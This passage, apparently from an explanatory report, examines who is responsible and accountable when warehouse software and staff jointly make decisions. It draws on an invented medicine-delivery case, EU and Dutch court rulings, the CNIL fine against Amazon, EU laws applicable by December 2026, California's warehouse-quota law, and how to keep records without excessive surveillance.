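In all of these accounts, people cannot escape responsibility by blaming the program. The decision to use the software for medicines also matters more in them than the choice of a box, although Floridi's default does not reflect this. All of them support some duty to change the system, regardless of who deserves blame for what happened on Tuesday.

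They diverge further if the director did nothing careless. Suppose the pharmacist had found no danger, the company had tested the software on medicine orders for six months, and every parcel had arrived on time. The program then learned a new pattern of staff moves that nobody could reasonably have expected, and the patient had her seizure. Thompson would find little individual blame, and Matthias would see a true responsibility gap. Simpson and Müller would accept the gap if the company had made the risk as low as feasible. Floridi would still hold everyone responsible by default, and a defender of corporate responsibility could ask the company to pay.

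Separating blame from compensation and prevention resolves much of this disagreement. The patient can have a fair claim to compensation even if nobody did anything wrong, and the company has to stop the program from repeating the move. People still disagree about whether calling someone "responsible" without fault encourages care or merely makes the word mean less. That depends partly on how people respond to being held responsible, which none of these philosophical arguments measures.

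## Legal accountability for joint decisions

The operations director who ignored the pharmacist's warning may deserve blame even if nobody asks her about it, but she is accountable only if someone can make her answer. The political scientist Mark Bovens set out the usual definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the company's own board. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The pharmacist could question the director but not impose consequences, so she was not a forum in the full sense.

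*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) distinguishes accountability from responsibility, drawing on a review of how people use the two words. A manager can delegate responsibility, which is the obligation to perform a task well, but usually can't delegate accountability, which is liability for making sure the task is done. For example, a director could ask an engineer to test software on medicine orders, but she would still be accountable if nobody tested it.

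With a joint decision, it is often unclear who the actor is. Bovens describes four possibilities:

| Who answers | In the medicine case | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | The company pays a fine | The director may lose nothing |
| The person at the top | The chief executive answers for everyone | He may have known nothing about it |
| Every member equally | The whole shift loses its bonus | The picker did his job perfectly |
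| Each person for their own part | The director answers for the missing label, the packer for the box | An outsider has to find out who did what |

The laws described here mostly hold the company responsible. But a regulator or court often still has to establish which decisions were made by a program and which by a person, because some legal rights depend on it.

### When a score counts as a decision

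Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

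Suspending a packer without pay would be significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, but moving her to the unloading doors for an evening probably wouldn't be. The requirement that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing is harder to apply, because a firm could try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve" after the program has finished.

The EU's Court of Justice limited a related way out in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court disagreed, for these reasons:

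1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR, and calculating a score can fall within it.
2. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.
3. If only the refusal counted, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. The bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made.
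4. So calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

The same reasoning could apply in a delivery fleet. If a software supplier scores drivers for fraud risk and a haulier suspends almost everyone with a high score, the supplier may be making automated decisions about the drivers, even though it does not employ them.

The court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. Its test also seems to concern how far the score determines the result, regardless of whether the person relying on it is careless. A manager with excellent reasons to trust a score could therefore still be drawing strongly on it, like the dairy operator who was right to obey every alert.

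A later ruling, on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025, dealt with what a person can learn about an automated decision. The company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complicated formula is not.

### Human review at Uber and Ola

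In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not convinced by Uber's claim that people had made the decision to close the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud. Uber said that specialist staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had or what they had actually assessed, and it considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

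In related rulings on the same day, the court ordered Uber and its rival Ola to tell drivers more about their programs. Ola, for example, had to explain how it used earnings profiles and fraud-probability scores. The companies' interest in protecting trade secrets did not justify withholding everything.

A Dutch appeal ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries, but its approach to evidence is sensible. Only the company knows who reviewed a case, for how long and with what information, so it should have to provide the proof. European data protection authorities had already said, in guidelines adopted in 2018, that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, which is close to the practical conditions for oversight described earlier. A firm that cited the shift supervisor's two minutes as human review would struggle to meet those conditions.

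### Amazon's scanners in France

The French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023 over its monitoring of warehouse workers (CNIL, *Employee monitoring*, 2024). Each worker carries a scanner that logs tasks such as shelving or packing an item, and the company uses the data to calculate indicators of quality, productivity and inactivity. Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which cut the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of such courts.

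The two bodies disagreed about three indicators but agreed about storage:

| What Amazon did | CNIL | Conseil d'État |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun": flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last one | Unlawful, because it tracked work to the second | Lawful |
| "Idle time": flagged a scanner unused for ten minutes or more | Unlawful, because workers might have to justify any pause | Lawful |
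| "Latency under ten minutes": flagged shorter gaps | Unlawful, for the same reason | Lawful |
| Kept all the data and indicators for 31 days | Excessive | Excessive for the indicators, without distinguishing between them |

Very quick scans can mean that a worker has put something in the wrong place. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court saw the first indicator, despite its name, as a way to find such errors and thought it did not pressure workers to work faster. The court also considered the idle-time indicator proportionate because it ignored short pauses and did not cover legally required breaks.

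CNIL describes the third indicator as recording interruptions of one to ten minutes, but PPC Land says the court treated it as monitoring scanners just before and after scheduled breaks, which would be much less intrusive. The court's focus on a narrower practice may explain part of the disagreement.

The ruling on storage is more useful to other logistics firms. CNIL accepted that Amazon needed scanners to run its warehouses. But it said supervisors can help a worker or move someone to a busier task using live data, with weekly totals as background, and don't need every detail of the past month. The court required Amazon to justify keeping each indicator for the full 31 days for the purposes it cited, and Amazon could not. Neither body found that 31 days is always too long. A firm that can explain why it needs a particular record for that period is in a much better position than one that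 keeps everything in case it proves useful.

### What applies in Europe in December 2026

Three newer EU laws bear on joint decisions, but their dates are easy to confuse. As Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out, an EU law can be "in force" long before its duties are "applicable", meaning that a regulator can enforce them. At the start of December 2026, the position is as follows:

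| Law | Status | Who it mainly affects in logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Member states had to have national laws in place by 2 December 2026 | Delivery and ride-hailing platforms |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk worker management | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | Suppliers and users of AI that manages staff |
| New Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makers of software and machines |

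The Platform Work Directive goes furthest in requiring human decisions. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and reply within two weeks if the worker requests a review. Staff who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform can't punish staff for doing so. The platform must also evaluate the systems' effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

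These rules would have addressed much of the Uber drivers' complaint. But a directive takes effect through national legislation, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce it directly against a private platform. The directive also covers only digital labour platforms, which organise paid work for customers through automated systems. It usually doesn't cover an ordinary warehouse with its own employees, even if software assigns every task.

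The European Commission's *AI Act* lists AI tools for managing workers, including those in warehouses, among the high-risk uses. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes monitoring, performance evaluation and task allocation in that category. Suppliers must design these systems to log events automatically and to let people understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Employers must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, tell workers about the system, and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

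None of those high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. Its opening paragraphs attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and will not move automatically if the standards are late again. Employers are already barred from using AI to recognise workers' emotions, with limited exceptions, and must take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI.

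The consolidated text in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500, this test applies to each type and model. A warehouse could therefore still run exempt software in 2030, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August that year.

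The labour-balancing program may not count as high-risk under the AI Act, whose high-risk category covers task allocation based on a person's behaviour or characteristics. A program that compares two queues and moves whichever packer is nearest may fall outside this definition, while one that picks the slowest packer would probably fall inside it. The second program might be no more likely to make a parcel late. This category addresses effects on workers and does not protect the customer waiting for medicine.

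An injured patient might have a claim under the Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. These rules would help a patient who has no access to the program.

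The claimant would still need to show that the software fell short of the safety people are entitled to expect. The supplier might reply that it sold the program for balancing queues and never offered it for urgent medicines. If the software went on the market before the new directive took effect, the 1985 directive would apply instead. The new directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not delay, so a customer who wanted compensation for a late kettle would have to rely on the sales contract.

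### Warehouse quotas in California

California's warehouse-quota law, AB 701, applies whether a manager or a program set the quota. Since January 2022, it has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of every quota they must meet and of what can happen if they miss it. Employers also can't enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules.

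Suppose the invented warehouse were in California and disciplined anyone who packed fewer than 40 boxes an hour. A packer who took ten minutes to go to the toilet would pack nearly seven fewer boxes. If she missed the target for that reason, the firm could not punish her, and it could not defend itself by saying that the software had calculated the target.

A worker who thinks a quota has broken these rules can ask her employer for a description of the quota and her own work-speed data for the last 90 days. The employer has 21 days to provide them. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of the request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

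Applying the law depends on agreeing what counts as a quota. In 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses proper notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying that it had no fixed quotas. If an employer ranks workers against one another and disciplines the slowest, each worker has a target, but nobody can state it in advance because it depends on how fast the others work.

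The law also covers only part of what software decides. It would not entitle the packer to an explanation of why the labour-balancing program moved her colleague. The GDPR probably wouldn't either, since the move was too minor. Most of the small choices that made the parcel late therefore fall outside both laws, and the firm has to decide who should answer for them.

### Duties inside a firm

Adensamer and colleagues examine this problem in organisations where employees make decisions with algorithmic support. They describe three ways in which introducing a program can go wrong:

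- Employees get new tasks, such as checking a model's output, without the training to do them.
- An employee stays responsible for decisions but has no authority to correct the system.
- Nobody assigns a task at all, because managers, developers, testers and users each assume that it belongs to someone else. Adensamer and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum".

The main proposed principle is that a person's responsibility can't be greater than their scope to decide. For instance, an employer that never gave a clerk the means to examine a program shouldn't hold the clerk accountable if the program discriminates. The principle would rule out blaming a shift supervisor for inputs he couldn't change, and so help prevent a moral crumple zone. It would not excuse a supervisor who had time to look at a recommendation, saw that it was dangerous and approved it anyway.

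Unlike Matthias's responsibility gap, a responsibility vacuum can arise around a simple program that everyone understands, and a manager can fill it by making someone responsible.

To find such problems before a system goes live, Adensamer and colleagues built a prototype tool called VerA. The organisation lists everyone involved and states who does each task, who has to deal with each kind of problem, who can stop or change the system, and who can complain to whom. "Nobody" is the default answer. The tool then flags combinations that look wrong. Applied to the warehouse that started selling medicines, its checks might give these warnings:

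| Check | Possible warning |
|---|---|
| Does every task have an owner? | Nobody reviews the software when the retailer adds a new kind of product |
| Is the evaluator independent? | The engineers who maintain the program also judge how well it works |
| Does someone have to deal with each problem? | Nobody handles cases where shorter queues cause late deliveries |
| Do people have authority to match? | The supervisor answers for the shift but can't add departure times to the program |
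| Can people reach one another? | The pharmacist has no route to the engineers |

The researchers planned to test VerA in case studies, but the pandemic prevented this, so they relied on discussions with experts and with representatives of Austrian employers and workers. Nobody has therefore shown that the tool reduces harm. It also can't detect a false answer. A director could enter the supervisor's name under "can stop the system" without mentioning that the supervisor has only two minutes to do so.

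Adensamer and colleagues cite evidence that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and rely less on automation. This is a good reason to make a named person responsible for reviewing important recommendations. But accountability can't make up for a lack of time. A reviewer who fears punishment and has three seconds per case may accept the program's recommendation because that is easier to defend.

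### Records for reconstructing a decision

An outsider can't question the right person without knowing who or what settled each part of the result. For every important step, the outsider would need five things: what the program recommended, the data and software version behind it, the options the person saw, what the person did and why, and the rule in force at the time. For the kettle and toaster, the records would look like this:

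| Record | Moving the fifth packer | Choosing the 60-litre box | Closing the trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Move one packer to unloading | Use a 40-litre box | Load the parcels on the list |
| Data and version | Length of each queue, but no departure times | Sizes of the items, but not the space left on the trailer | Recommended box sizes, not the ones packers used |
| Options shown | Cancel within two minutes | Go one size up | None at the dock |
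| Human response and reason | None: the supervisor was at a jammed conveyor | Chose 60 litres because the items fit without rearranging | The loader shut the doors on time, as required |
| Rule in force | Silence counts as consent | One size up is allowed | Hold only for 20 parcels or more |

If the software stored the supervisor's silence as "approved", an investigator would reasonably conclude that he had considered the move and agreed to it. A separate code for "no response" would take almost no effort to add and could save him from unfair blame.

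The records also need shared parcel and trailer numbers and synchronised clocks. No single column shows why the parcel missed its trailer, so an investigator has to use those numbers to connect the larger box to the load list. The kettle and toaster reached the dock at 19:20, five minutes before the doors closed. If the dock scanner's clock ran six minutes fast, the parcel would seem to have arrived at 19:26. The investigator would then blame slow packing and might never notice that the trailer was ten litres short of space.

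An engineer with the original data and software version can rerun the labour-balancing program with the departure times added and see what it would have done. This is harder with a program that learns, because the firm must also save what the program had learned by 18:15 that day. A language-model agent can give different answers to the same input, so the firm must also store the agent's original output and any explanation it gave to staff.

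People's stated reasons can also be unreliable. If the firm punishes packers who override the algorithm for convenience, they will probably select "item did not fit" from the menu. Requiring a single tap for routine changes and a proper explanation only for serious ones would give less detail but avoid the paperwork that discourages overrides.

### Do better records mean more surveillance?

Records kept to hold a company to account can also help it watch its staff, which is a serious concern. A packer who handles 40 boxes an hour packs 320 in an eight-hour shift. If she changed the recommended box as often as Alibaba's packers did, for 5.8 per cent of packages, the company would collect about 19 changes with her explanations every shift, and nearly 400 in a month of 21 shifts. A manager could easily use these records to decide whom to dismiss.

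Removing the packer's name protects her less than it seems to, because only four people were packing on that line and anyone with the rota could probably work out who used the 60-litre box. A promise of anonymity therefore also needs a rule about how the data is used, such as the agreement at LogisticsCorp that nobody would measure individual performance. It also needs a works council or regulator that can enforce the rule.

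If the firm deletes records quickly, they may also be gone before a patient discovers, perhaps months later, that a late parcel was linked to a staffing program. Keeping only the records of deliveries that went wrong would make the staff's judgement look worse than it is, because the firm would lose the records of overrides that did no harm or prevented a delay. A better compromise would be to strip worker and workstation details from routine records within days and keep the rest for statistics. The firm could store full records of serious failures separately, for a stated period, and open them only for an investigation.

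This seems compatible with the French ruling, which was based on the company storing every indicator for the same long period without showing why each was necessary. It would also fit the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, which data protection law overrides where the two conflict. A regulator could still find a particular record excessive, and the firm would have to justify keeping it.

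Access to records matters as much as their contents. California's law lets workers obtain their own speed data, so they can use the measurements a manager cites against them as evidence in their own defence. Managers' use of records should also be traceable. CNIL criticised Amazon because several people shared one account for its video surveillance software, which made it harder to tell who had viewed the footage. A log of who opened a packer's records, and for what purpose, would help hold the people monitoring packers accountable.

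Much of the most intrusive monitoring would also not have helped explain the missed trailer. None of Amazon's three indicators would have revealed the missing departure times or the shortage of space. Even finding out why the supervisor failed to respond would not require tracking his movements around the building, because the conveyor's fault log would show the jam and he could explain the rest himself.
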